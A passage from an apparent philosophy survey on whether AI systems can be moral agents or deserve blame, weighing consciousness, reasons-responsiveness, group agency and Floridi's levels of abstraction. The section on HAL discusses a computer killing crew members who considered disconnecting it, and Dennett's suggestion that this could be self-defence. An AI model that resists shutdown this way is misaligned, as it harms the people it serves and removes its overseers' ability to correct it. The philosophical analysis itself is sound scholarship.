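- grasping basic principles, for example that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it;
- noticing the facts that bring a principle into play, such as a loaded gun pointed at someone's head;
- applying the principle correctly in clear cases, so as to see that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person.

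Himma argues that all four of these capacities presuppose consciousness, so whether a computer could be a moral agent depends on whether it could be conscious. The capacities themselves give little support to this claim. A current language model can explain why the rule against murder forbids setting fire to someone, and if Himma denies that this is real knowledge, he needs a reason beyond the list. His more persuasive reason concerns accountability, since he thinks it is irrational to praise or censure anything that cannot feel pride or shame.

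Bernáth supports his view with an example. You blame someone for a misdeed, and she agrees that you have good reason to be angry. She sees that she should have acted differently and promises to do better, but she feels nothing. Bernáth thinks you would wonder whether blaming her had any point, since telling her why the act was unacceptable would have been enough. If she had done something truly evil, however, he expects you would stay angry and want her to feel worse. People who stay angry with her do not seem to think her lack of guilt excuses her. The example may therefore show only that blaming people who feel no guilt is sometimes useless, not that they do not deserve blame.

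### Semler's case for moral agency without consciousness

Semler distinguishes the claim that a being must be conscious to possess the capacities that make it a moral agent from the claim that a being with those capacities must be conscious to exercise them. A pianist under anaesthetic, for example, still has the ability to play but cannot exercise it. The thesis rejects both claims, while *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) argues only against the first.

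Both works are about phenomenal consciousness. Semler accepts that moral agents need access consciousness, meaning that information in one part of the mind is available to other parts, such as memory and reasoning. A zombie has access consciousness. It can register that its hand is on a hot stove, pull the hand away and remember to be careful next time, but it feels no pain.

On possession, Semler considers four capacities, starting with intentional action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Believing that Switzerland is a country does not feel like anything, and Semler says the same is true of wanting a marker pen to write on a whiteboard. People want pens for the sake of other things, though, and someone who sides with Véliz will say that such a chain of wants has to end in something the person cares about, and that caring is felt. Semler replies that the aim behind wanting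 the pen, such as sharing one's knowledge, need not come with a feeling either. Semler allows that the chain might end in a feeling of fulfilment, but it is unclear whether that feeling is part of the desire, since nobody feels fulfilled while still wanting the pen. On a popular theory, a state is a desire because of how it works with belief to produce action, not because of how it feels.

Semler next turns to moral concepts, and distinguishes the concept of pain that people get by feeling it from the one they use to think about the pain of others. A being with only the second would know that creatures in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. In a well-known thought experiment, a scientist called Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether she learns anything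 when she first sees red, but Semler observes that they assume she already had the concept of red.

A moral agent must also respond to moral reasons. If one path home would injure a bystander and a longer one would not, the agent has to see the injury as a reason to take the longer path. Véliz says that an agent can change course for a reason only if it can feel moved by that reason. Semler answers that people often decide without any such feeling, and sometimes against it. If we learned that feelings had not influenced a woman's long series of careful moral decisions, we would not conclude that she had failed to respond to moral reasons.

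The dispute is sharpest over moral understanding, the last of the four. Semler adopts the philosopher Alison Hills's account, on which someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, give one in their own words, and reach conclusions about similar cases. None of these abilities obviously involves feeling. Véliz would answer that a being needs at least a little experience of pleasure and pain as a basis for imagining the rest. Semler doubts that such imagining explains moral understanding. A person who has occasionally been sad cannot claim on that basis to understand depression, and depressed people rightly object when someone makes that claim. People also understand why it is wrong to torment an octopus, even though nobody can imagine how one suffers.

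Semler admits that the people in these examples are all conscious, and that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. Semler therefore ends by challenging defenders of the feeling requirement to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why having felt some pain should help with the rest of morality. They might answer that an unfeeling being, having no experience of pain, could only take it on trust that pain is bad. But people take many moral truths on trust, and this does not usually excuse them when they act against what they know.

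Semler also considers whether exercising moral agency requires feelings, either to motivate agents or to guide them. Semler argues that if only feelings could motivate, people would always act for the sake of their own pleasure, a theory most philosophers reject. This doesn't follow, because a motive can be felt without being selfish. Someone who feels compassion wants to relieve another person's suffering, not to obtain a pleasant state. Semler's case is stronger when it relies on the account of desire already given, on which an unfeeling being could want others to be well off. Feelings can guide people by helping them notice moral problems and react quickly, but fear and frustration also lead them into bad decisions, and reasoning can guide them too.

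Philosophers of human responsibility disagree in much the same way. In *Responsibility and Consciousness*, King and Carruthers (2022) hold that consciousness is relevant to moral responsibility but not necessary for it. Neil Levy holds that only access consciousness matters for responsibility and that phenomenal consciousness is unnecessary. In *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, Madva (2019) argues against Levy's position.

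### A person who cannot feel pain

A few people have congenital insensitivity to pain, so cuts, burns and broken bones do not hurt them as they hurt others. If moral understanding required experience of bodily pain, these people should have trouble understanding injury. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) compared a group of them with other people on three tasks. Judging from their ratings of painful situations described in words, the patients knew as much about other people's pain as the comparison group did. They were also about as likely to see pain in a face. But when they watched videos of injuries in which the victim showed no reaction, their pain ratings were lower and more variable, and they were less upset.

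These results count against the claim that understanding harm requires having felt bodily pain. Nobody would excuse the man on the roof on learning that he was born with the condition. The results are much weaker evidence against Véliz's version, which requires only some sense of pleasure and pain, because people with the condition can still be lonely, frightened or heartbroken. According to Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, a later brain-imaging study co-authored by Nicolas Danziger suggested that empathy for pain can draw on several parts of the brain, including some involved in emotion.

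The video task gives Véliz some support, since the patients underestimated pain when nobody's face or voice revealed it. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports similar evidence from an experiment that used hypnosis to dull people's own pain. But responding less strongly to someone's injury is different from failing to understand that it is bad, and the patients' answers to the verbal questions suggest that they did understand this.

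### A psychopath who feels pain

Psychopaths, as people usually describe them, are the opposite of the pain-insensitive patients in that they know what pain is like but do not care about it in others. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 121 male prisoners while the men looked at pictures of hands and feet, some of which were being hurt, for instance by a closing door. They asked the men to imagine the events happening sometimes to themselves and sometimes to someone else. The 37 men who scored highest for psychopathy showed typical brain responses when they imagined being hurt themselves, but not when they imagined another person being hurt.

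If this picture is right, feeling pain is not enough for moral concern. Véliz accepts that sentience is necessary but not sufficient, and says that moral agents may also need emotions such as guilt and compassion, which require sentience. She also suggests that psychopaths may be less sentient than other people, citing evidence that the more callous ones tolerate more pain. The prisoners responded typically when they imagined themselves injured, which fits this suggestion poorly, though imagining pain is not the same as feeling it.

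Psychopaths are also an awkward case for Semler. If they can reason about morality but are not fully responsible because they cannot appreciate moral reasons, then appreciating those reasons seems to require more than reasoning, and a zombie might lack that ability too. Semler has two replies. Psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly. Or, if they are not moral agents, the explanation may be their poor self-control and planning rather than their lack of fellow feeling.

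But the usual description of psychopaths may be wrong. Larsen cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, which combined 23 studies of 4,376 people and found only subtle differences in moral judgment between psychopaths and others. *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* describes an experiment in which psychopaths' brains responded less than other people's to scenes of hands touching or being hurt, but the gap narrowed when the researchers told the psychopaths to empathise. Psychopaths may be able to feel for others but usually not bother to, which would make them easier to blame.

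### A zombie that hides the body

Suppose a zombie copy of the man on the roof kills the neighbour after studying his habits for weeks and loosening the chimney pot. It then buries him under the cellar floor and tells the police he has gone abroad. It can also explain, as clearly as anyone, why killing is wrong. Semler discusses a more penitent zombie, which has harmed someone, knows it did wrong and offers compensation. This zombie lacks only a sense of what being harmed feels like, and Semler sees no reason why that should excuse it.

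The hidden body is weaker evidence of guilt than it seems. People who break unjust laws also hide from the police, so burying the body shows only that the zombie expects others to punish it. The zombie's explanation is better evidence that it understands why killing is wrong.

The claim most open to challenge here is that a being that cannot feel cannot value anything. The zombie wants the neighbour dead and wants to stay out of prison, and for weeks it gives up other things for both aims. If valuing something means letting it steadily guide one's choices, the zombie has values, and they are terrible. Véliz can insist that valuing includes a feeling, but she then has to explain why lacking that feeling excuses the zombie, when it made the same choices as a human murderer and could give the same reasons for them.

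But the intuition that the zombie is guilty may not be reliable. It is hard to picture someone burying a body without also imagining dread or satisfaction, and a reader who imagines those feelings is no longer thinking about a zombie. Physicalists will add that the case is impossible, because an exact physical copy of the man would feel whatever he feels. Even if they are right, a machine might still have a person's abilities without a person's feelings, because it is not a physical copy of anyone.

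### When nobody knows whether a machine feels

For Himma and Véliz, anyone unsure whether an AI system is conscious must also be unsure whether it could be to blame. In a thesis, Semler points out that if moral agency depended on something no test could detect, nobody could ever establish that a new kind of being was a moral agent. This difficulty does not show that the view is false, but it gives people a reason to look for indirect evidence of consciousness, as they already do with animals.

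*Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030* (2023) argues that people owe moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030. The same reasoning does not apply to blame. A one-in-ten chance that a child is asleep under a tarpaulin is enough reason not to drive over it, but we should not call a man a murderer because there is a one-in-ten chance that he was on the roof.

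Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the crane agent feels something. That might be enough to make it wrong to treat the agent in ways that would be cruel if it did feel. On Véliz's view, it would also mean at least a nine-in-ten chance that blaming the agent for the neighbour's death is a mistake. On Semler's view, whether the agent is to blame depends on whether it could understand that the neighbour's presence was a reason to stop the crane, and could have stopped it for that reason, regardless of how likely it is to feel anything.

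## The view that a machine with the right capacities would be responsible

A strong enough reason, such as the sight of a child on the pavement, could have stopped the man on the roof from killing his neighbour, but no reason could have stopped the gale. Some philosophers think this is why only the man is to blame. On their view, blame depends on a being's ability to respond to reasons, whatever it is made of, so an AI agent with the man's abilities would be to blame for the same killing.

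As noted in the discussion of consciousness, nobody can observe another being's inner states. Tollon (2019) uses this difficulty to support the present view in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, and proposes defining moral agency by function rather than by inner states.

### Recognising a reason and acting on it

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza have developed an influential account of the abilities that responsibility requires. It begins by distinguishing two kinds of control, which Fischer (2006) calls regulative and guidance control in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*. A person with regulative control could have chosen and done something else. Guidance control requires only that the person guides the act in a certain way, and Fischer thinks this is enough for responsibility.

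Suppose a demon was watching the man on the roof and would have forced him to push the pot if he had wavered. He never wavered, so the demon did nothing. The man could not have avoided pushing the pot, yet he pushed it for his own reasons and still seems blameworthy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Fischer therefore considers only the part of the man's thinking that actually produced the act, which Fischer calls the mechanism, and asks how it would have responded to other reasons.

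An agent has guidance control of an act if the mechanism behind it is the agent's own and is "moderately reasons-responsive". According to Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, this responsiveness has two parts:

- Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons. There must be a range of possible situations in which the same mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise. These situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral.
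- Reactivity is the ability to turn recognised reasons into choices and acts. There need be only one possible situation in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise because of it. That reason need not be moral.

Todd and Tognazzini use the purchase of a $50 concert ticket to show why the reasons an agent recognises must form a pattern. If the buyer would recognise $5 million as too much but not $6 million, she does not really understand prices, and it would be strange to hold her responsible for the purchase. Recognising more reasons does not help if they are just as odd. McKenna mentions a woman who would refuse to help a man only if he wore a Yankees cap, had just sung a Beatles song or smelled of garlic. Fischer and Ravizza suggest imagining a sane interviewer who questions the agent and checks that the answers are coherent.

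Fischer and Ravizza (1998) require more receptivity (recognising reasons) than reactivity (acting on them). People often see a good reason and ignore it, as the man on the roof did when he saw that his neighbour would die. If responsibility required people to act on every sufficient reason they recognised, nobody would be to blame for anything they did while knowing better. Fischer and Ravizza also hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. On this view, if the man would have stopped for a police officer, he had enough self-control to stop for the neighbour. Recognising one reason is much weaker evidence that a person can recognise others, because someone can understand money and still be blind to other people's pain.

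### Ten reasons to stop

The following example is invented. In the original case, the reason to stop is that the neighbour will die. Nine variations each add one more reason and change nothing else. The table gives the responses of the man with the chimney pot, the gale and the AI agent that controls the crane. "Ignores" means recognising the reason but carrying on, and "misses" means not recognising it.

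| Reason to stop | Killer | Gale | Crane agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour will die | Ignores | – | Ignores |
| A stranger will die too | Ignores | – | Ignores |
| A child will die too | Stops | – | Ignores |
| It would break a promise to wait until one o'clock | Ignores | – | Misses |
| It would disrupt a funeral in the street | Ignores | – | Misses |
| A police officer is watching | Stops | – | Ignores |
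| The owner of the building has ordered a halt | Ignores | – | Stops |
| The debris would destroy valuable equipment | Ignores | – | Stops |
| Fog makes it hard to aim | Stops | – | Stops |
| The job would be easier in an hour | Stops | – | Stops |
| **Reasons recognised** | **10** | **0** | **8** |
| **Reasons acted on** | **4** | **0** | **4** |

The gale fails both parts of the test. The killer passes both, since he recognises every reason and acts on four of them. The crane agent misses two reasons, but both concern social obligations, and a newcomer to the country might have a similar gap. It recognises that deaths are reasons to stop, and it does stop for some other reasons. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, it therefore responds to reasons well enough to be responsible.

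The totals are only a rough guide. Another agent might also recognise eight reasons and act on four, but see one death as a reason to stop and not two deaths. That agent would fail, because this pattern is as strange as the buyer's attitude to the $6 million ticket. A man with an irresistible urge to push the pot would also fail, even if he recognised all ten reasons, because he could not act on any of them.

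The crane agent never stops for a moral reason. Fischer and Ravizza can allow this, because they think that an agent that can stop for its owner's orders can also stop for a death. This is plausible for a person, who uses the same self-control in both cases, but less so for a machine. Developers could train an agent so that orders halt the crane but the deaths it registers do not affect its movements. Its obedience would then be no evidence that it could have stopped for the neighbour. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) raises a similar doubt about people, arguing from psychopathy that receptivity and reactivity each divide into separate systems. If that is right, a responsible agent needs some ability to act specifically on moral reasons.

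### Phobias and blind spots

The philosopher Alfred Mele objects that weak reactivity is too easy to satisfy. He gives the example of Fred, who is so afraid of going outside that he has not left his house for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. Fred would have gone out if the house had been on fire, so he can react to at least one reason, but Mele doubts that this makes him responsible for staying at home. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, answer that Fred is responsible but not necessarily blameworthy. His urge to stay inside is strong but not irresistible, so he differs from someone whose brain another person controls. They suggest that the drastic incentive Fred needs could help explain why he is not to blame. Passing their test would therefore not settle whether a machine was to blame, since that would also depend on how strong a reason it needed to stop.

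Todd and Tognazzini object to the other half of the account. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he cannot see this about yours. If his pattern of recognition is understandable, the account implies that he is responsible for slapping you, although he could not see the reason against it. If the pattern is not understandable, the account implies that he is not responsible even for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason. Both results seem wrong. They propose that, to be responsible, an agent must be able to recognise the reason that is actually present.

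Their proposal matters for machines because machines may have blind spots that no person of similar ability would have. An agent could recognise nine of the ten reasons in the table, and so score better overall than the crane agent, but be unable to recognise the reason that mattered, the neighbour's death.

Fischer and Ravizza's other condition, that the mechanism must be the agent's own, raises a different problem. Fischer says people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. As they grow up, they come to believe that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to what they do. Mele describes Phil, a philosopher who cares about other people and behaves normally but has concluded that moral responsibility is a useful myth. Fischer and Ravizza accept that Phil is not responsible. But a murderer should not escape blame by adopting a philosophical theory.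 The condition would also let developers free an AI agent of responsibility by training it to believe it had none. Someone who finds that unacceptable can drop the condition about self-belief and keep the rest of the account.

### HAL and the ability to think about one's own thoughts

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship, kills the astronaut Frank Poole and three hibernating members of the crew after Frank and another astronaut discuss whether to disconnect it. Dennett's essay *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997) begins with the legal idea of *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind, which requires a purpose, a belief or negligence. The law does not require remorse or any other emotion. Dennett points out that being cold-blooded does not excuse a murderer, and that Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could have a guilty mind.

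Dennett holds that responsibility requires higher-order intentionality, which means having beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires. From the intentional stance, Deep Blue had limited purposes and beliefs, but it showed little sign of this capacity. An agent in the wider world has to notice when its thinking has become repetitive and correct it. Deep Blue avoided searching the same sequence of moves twice, but its designers had fixed that habit in advance. It could not examine the settings that guided its search and decide that they were bad. HAL, by contrast, remarks that it has never seen anything like a certain fault and that it cannot shake its suspicions about the mission.

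The ability to think about its own desires would make an agent more open to reasons. An agent that only wants to clear the roof by noon can compare ways of doing so. If it can also think about that desire, it can ask whether finishing by noon is worth a life, and someone else can persuade it that it isn't. But an agent may not need to reflect every time. A driver who brakes for a child without thinking still responds to a reason, and Semler notes that an agent can respond to reasons without deliberating about them. Dennett's condition is most plausible if it requires only that the agent could reflect if it had cause to.

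Dennett also thinks HAL would need some understanding of human life, though only a little, since we still blame people who are bad at imagining what others go through. The practical way to give a machine this understanding would be to let it grow up in a human-like body. In principle, though, programmers could write the same information by hand, and Dennett thinks the result would have the same moral standing. Fischer and Ravizza disagree because they think responsibility depends partly on how an agent came to be the way it is.

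Dennett argues that something like HAL could be guilty, then considers what might excuse it. HAL might have gone insane under the strain of the mission. It might have been like a victim of brainwashing, who can no longer be "moved by reasons". Or it might have acted under duress, since it faced disconnection and may not have known that Dave could reverse the disconnection. Dennett suggests that this could justify killing in self-defence. He reaches no firm verdict on HAL, but these excuses set it apart from a storm because they apply only to a being that could otherwise have been guilty.

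### From companies to machines

HAL is fictional, but companies and states are real, and List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, uses them to argue that a responsible agent need not have a mind like ours. The argument has five steps:

1. Social scientists cannot explain what some organised groups do without attributing beliefs and goals to them, which is a provisional reason to think that the groups have them.
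2. An agent can be responsible if it can make moral judgements about its choices and respond to them, has the information it needs to do so, and controls which option it takes.
3. Some groups meet these conditions. A company may have an ethics committee and a compliance department, and outsiders can challenge its decisions with reasons and get reasons back.
4. Such a group is not a biological organism.
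5. So an AI system that met the same conditions could be responsible too.

List goes further and describes group agents, such as companies, as AI systems made up of people instead of electronics. If that description is right, a guilty company is already an AI system that is responsible for what it did.

One of List's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the company's safety procedures terrible, but the law held nobody as responsible as the disaster seemed to warrant. List thinks that blaming the company itself might have made up for this. But the lack of other people to blame doesn't show that the company was responsible. When a hurricane causes enormous damage and few people are to blame, nobody concludes that the hurricane must be. A company or a machine must have the right abilities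 to be responsible. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, likewise warn that having goals and acting on them is not enough, since toddlers and many animals do that.

One objection is that groups are made of people, so perhaps the members of the company did everything and they alone are responsible. List replies that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. In an invented case, three directors of a ferry company must decide whether a ship is safe to sail. They agree that it is safe only if the hull is sound, the crew is trained and the weather is good. The company's rule is to vote on each point and then draw the conclusion that follows.

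| | Hull sound? | Crew trained? | Weather good? | Safe to sail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three directors think the ship is unsafe, but the company concludes that it is safe and sends it out. The company's judgement therefore cannot simply be what most of its members think. This does not excuse the directors, who could have foreseen the result of their rule and objected. List accepts that members can be to blame for designing, authorising or carrying out what a group does. The claim is only that the members' blame may not account for all of the blame.

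In a version that applies more directly to machines, the objection is that a company can respond to moral reasons because it employs people who can, whereas an AI system contains no such people. List answers that responsibility depends on whether the whole system responds to reasons, which different materials might make possible. Companies show that a responsible agent need not be a single organism, but they give List's claim only limited support, because every company that responds to reasons relies on members who understand them. A brain responds to reasons although no single nerve cell does, so a responsible agent's parts need not understand anything. No known example combines both features, as a responsible machine would have to, but nothing about companies or brains rules this out.

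Some philosophers doubt that group agents exist. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts them with an account in which individuals synchronise their intentions, and asks whether groups really exist. If they do not, List loses the best example of a responsible agent without a human-like mind. His conditions for responsibility could still be correct, and one could apply them to a machine without comparing it to a company.

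### Doing wrong without being to blame

The view that the right abilities would make a machine responsible allows for a machine that has only some of them. Semler distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. A deontic moral agent can do things that are morally right or wrong ("deontic" refers to what people must, may and must not do). A responsible moral agent can also deserve blame for doing wrong. Every responsible moral agent is therefore a deontic one, but a deontic moral agent need not be responsible.

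| Kind of agent | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Deontic moral agent | Intentional action and moral concepts |
| Responsible moral agent | Both of these, together with responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding |

A lion that kills a gazelle acts intentionally, but it has no idea of right and wrong, so it does nothing wrong. Following a moral rule is not enough for moral agency either. A toddler may share his toys only because other children will then play with him, and he would stop if not sharing worked better. To act for moral reasons, he needs moral concepts. One test of having a concept is being able to combine it freely with other concepts. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary.

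Lennie, in John Steinbeck's novel *Of Mice and Men*, has a serious cognitive impairment and accidentally kills animals and eventually a person. He knows to some extent that he has done wrong. Semler, following McKenna, thinks Lennie's acts are wrong but he is not responsible for them. One could object that people like Lennie are responsible, but to a lower degree. Semler replies that responsibility comes in degrees, but a being either can or cannot be the source of a wrong act.

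Semler argues that an agent can do wrong without being responsible for it, using the example of Kanav, who is coerced into stealing a coworker's dog. Kanav does wrong but is not to blame, and Semler infers that there could be agents who can do wrong but can never be to blame for it. However, a serious enough threat might make stealing the dog the right thing to do. Kanav's act might also be wrong because he is generally able to be responsible for what he does. Semler finds this implausible, since it would make the simple ability to do wrong depend on a more sophisticated ability that Kanav is not using.

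The requirement of moral understanding is also open to an objection. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes he should turn him in. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly holds that Huck responds to the moral reasons without realising it. Semler agrees, but denies that Huck deserves praise, because he does not understand why helping Jim is right. Many readers admire Huck for this decision, and if they are right, praise does not require understanding. By contrast, a machine could explain perfectly why betraying Jim would be wrong and still betray him, because it lacked the capacity to act on that reason. Semler would not hold that machine responsible either.

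The invented crane agent recognises that killing the neighbour would be wrong, and it stops for orders and fog. If an agent that can act on some reasons can act on any reason, it could have stopped for the neighbour, so it may be to blame for his death. But if its training left it unable to act on any moral reason, and it really has intentions and moral concepts, Semler's theory implies that it wronged the neighbour without being to blame. The people who put it in charge of a crane may be to blame for doing so, but nobody would be to blame for the agent's own wrong.

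## The view that machines are moral agents without being responsible

Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, argue that something can do evil without being to blame for it, and in later work they call some machines moral agents for this reason. On this view, a machine that causes a death could be a moral agent, unlike a gale, even if nobody can sensibly blame it. Semler's deontic moral agents can also do wrong without being to blame, but they need intentions and moral concepts, which Floridi and Sanders do not require.

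### A third kind of evil

Philosophers have traditionally divided evil into moral evil, such as murder and torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and floods. Floridi and Sanders add artificial evil, which comes from things people have made. One of their examples is a computer monitor that restarts during an operation because its software clashes with another program, putting the patient at greater risk.

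They apply the word "evil" first to actions, and only then to whatever performs them. An action is evil if it does, or could do, severe and unnecessary damage to whatever it affects, so one can call it evil without knowing anything about the mind behind it. In this paper, an agent is anything that affects its surroundings. An autonomous agent also has some control over what it does, senses and responds to its surroundings, and pursues its own goals without direct help.

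| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous** | A person, an animal | A robot, a computer virus |
| **Not autonomous** | A flood, an earthquake | Traffic, inflation, pollution |

Moral evil comes from natural autonomous agents who are responsible for what they do. Natural evil comes from events such as floods, but also from people who are not responsible, such as healthy carriers who do not know they are spreading a disease. The woman who infected her grandfather would therefore be a source of natural evil, like the gale. Artificial evil comes from anything in the right-hand column.

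Floridi and Sanders also claim that technology turns natural evil into moral evil. Once people can foresee and prevent famines and floods, they share responsibility for the ones they allow to happen. On their view, any future death from smallpox would be a moral evil. Suppose a forecast had warned of the gale, and the owner of the building knew that the chimney pot was loose. The neighbour's death would then be a moral evil, even though the gale itself was no different. This seems to conflict with the paper's own definition, on which any evil that a flood produces is natural, whether or not someone could have prevented it. The claim is more convincing if it means only that people become responsible for more as they become able to prevent more.

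Floridi and Sanders distinguish artificial evil from moral evil, though one might object that people make the machines. They count pollution as moral evil because it depends directly on what people do, but they compare the makers of autonomous machines to parents. Parents may be partly to blame for what a child does, but we do not normally blame them for the crimes of their grown-up children. Unlike grown-up children, however, these machines do not take over the responsibility that their makers give up. Floridi and Sanders accept this, comparing the machines to pets, which can do a great deal of harm without being to blame. They conclude that some evil may be nobody's fault.

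### Three criteria and a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set a higher standard for agents, which Floridi (2013) restates with more examples in *The Ethics of Information*. They think nobody can say whether something is an agent without first choosing a level of abstraction, the set of observable features used to describe it. Floridi models this approach on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. Turing decided that a judge could observe only a typed conversation, and asked what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent under those conditions, without defining intelligence itself.

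If we observe only that a thing affects its surroundings, we cannot distinguish a woman called Alice from an earthquake. Floridi thinks that an earthquake should not count as an agent, so he adds three criteria:

- Interactivity. The system and its surroundings can act on each other.
- Autonomy. The system can change its state without a direct prompt from outside. This is weaker than autonomy in the 2001 paper, because it does not require goals.
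- Adaptability. The system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it appears to learn from experience.

An agent that meets all three criteria is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Floridi defines evil broadly, as damage to anything one can describe as information, including a computer file. Someone who rejects that definition can keep the three criteria and count only harm to people and animals as evil.

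To show what the theory implies, Floridi imagines an observer watching two agents, H and W, at a hospital bed. Both record the patient's condition, make flexible decisions and revise their methods after successes and failures. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other a machine, but the observer cannot tell which. Floridi concludes that anyone who calls the human a moral agent must say the same of the machine. This follows only if the observer can see everything that matters morally, and a murder and an accident can look the same on a security camera even though they differ morally.

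### A storm, a thermostat, a box of beads and a killer

Floridi's learning program is MENACE, which the computer scientist Donald Michie described in 1961. It plays noughts and crosses with matchboxes. It has 304 boxes, one for each position in which it might have to move, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. The operator opens the box for the current position and draws a bead at random. After a loss, the operator removes the beads that MENACE played. After a draw, the operator replaces each of those beads with two of the same colour, and after a win, with four.

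Suppose a box contains one red, one blue and one green bead, so each move has a one in three chance. If MENACE plays red and wins, the box will contain four red beads out of six, and the chance of red will rise to two in three. If it plays red and loses, it will never play red from that position again. After enough games it can no longer lose.

Someone who watches many games sees that MENACE's way of choosing moves changes with experience, so MENACE is adaptable and counts as an agent. Someone who can also see inside the boxes sees that the rule, drawing a bead at random, has stayed the same and only the contents of the boxes have changed. At this level MENACE is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

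The table applies the criteria to four cases. The verdict on the gale is an application of Floridi's definitions to a new example.

| | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gale | Yes: it pushes against the house, which deflects it | Yes: it rises and drops without a direct prompt | No, on most descriptions |
| Thermostat | Yes | No: it changes only when the temperature does | Depends on the description |
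| MENACE | Yes | Yes | Yes if the beads are hidden, otherwise no |
| Killer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Floridi lists an ordinary thermostat as adaptable when the observer has only a thirty-second video of it, and a hospital thermostat as not adaptable when the observer can see its inputs, state and output. Neither thermostat is an agent, because neither is autonomous. The gale fails only on adaptability, so the distinction between machines and storms depends mostly on that criterion.

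### Morality as a threshold

For an agent whose observable features are numbers, the theory gives a formula for being morally good. The agent is good, at the chosen level of abstraction, if at every moment

*f*(*o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ) ≤ *t*

where *o*₁ to *o*ₙ are the values of the observable features, *f* is a function that combines them into one number, and *t* is the tolerance. An agent that exceeds the tolerance is evil. For a hospital thermostat that monitors patients, *f* could measure how far their well-being is from what they want it to be. For a program that filters email, it could be the percentage of messages that the program sorts wrongly. If the tolerance is 1%, a filter that misplaces three messages out of 200 is morally bad.

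People set the tolerance using their own ethical judgement. Floridi doubts that anyone could measure everything relevant about a human being, so the threshold for humans usually rests on rough consensus.

The formula alone does not distinguish agents from other things, since one could also calculate whether a gale had exceeded a tolerance of zero deaths. It may not measure morality, either. Semler points out that when people say a malfunctioning computer is doing the wrong thing, they mean that it is not doing what it is for, not that it has committed a moral wrong. The email filter seems to be bad in this sense. The thermostat is a better example for Floridi, because its standard is the welfare of patients. But one can say that it is worse for patients to suffer than not to, without saying that anything acted wrongly.

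### Floridi's answers to four objections

Some people would object that machines have no purposes. Floridi replies that many machines behave in a goal-directed way, and that one could add goal-directedness as a fourth criterion without excluding those machines. He leaves it out because he wants the theory to cover organisations and other groups whose harmful effects may not be anyone's goal.

A second objection is that a moral agent must intend what it does. Floridi answers that we cannot observe anyone's intentions directly, and that intentions matter only later, when we ask whether the agent is responsible. He adds that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, could still regard people as sources of good and harm if people had no minds. That is true, but consequentialists can also regard the weather as a source of good and harm.

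Floridi replies to the objection that machines are not free by arguing that they are not deterministic and that they could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. Keshet's point that a random draw is not a choice applies to the first part of this reply. The second part assumes that machines choose, which the objector denies.

Floridi takes the objection from responsibility most seriously. He agrees that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a machine, but denies that something must deserve praise or blame to be a moral agent. He calls an agent "accountable" if it is the source of a good or evil action, and "responsible" only if it also has the right intentions and other mental states. This use of "accountable" can mislead, because the two words mean nearly the same in ordinary English. If HAL meets the three criteria, it is accountable for killing the astronauts, but to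 blame only if it also has a mental life.

Floridi supports the distinction with three examples. Parents judge what a young child does before the child is responsible for anything. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person does something good, though for the dog it is a game. Oedipus killed his father despite trying not to, and Floridi regards him as the source of an evil for which he was not responsible.

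The examples of the child and Oedipus show that an act can be bad without the agent being to blame, and Semler agrees with Floridi and Sanders about this. But they do not show that a moral agent can lack a mind, because the child has begun to understand right and wrong, and Oedipus understood them well but lacked a crucial fact. Only the example of the dog supports the stronger claim, and many people would call the dog useful and lovable without thinking it acts morally.

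Floridi also notes that people could monitor and modify a machine that does evil, cut it off from other systems, or delete it, much as antivirus software repairs, isolates or deletes an infected file. He says this is no more a punishment than building higher banks to stop a river from flooding. But the comparison with a river weakens his view, because it shows that people can deal with a source of harm without regarding it as a moral agent.

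### Whether a tornado would qualify

Véliz, who thinks that moral agents must be able to feel, objects that tornadoes can also "go about their business without human help", but nobody concludes from this that they are agents, much less moral agents. Floridi can agree, since autonomy is only one of his three criteria and he says himself that a pendulum has it.

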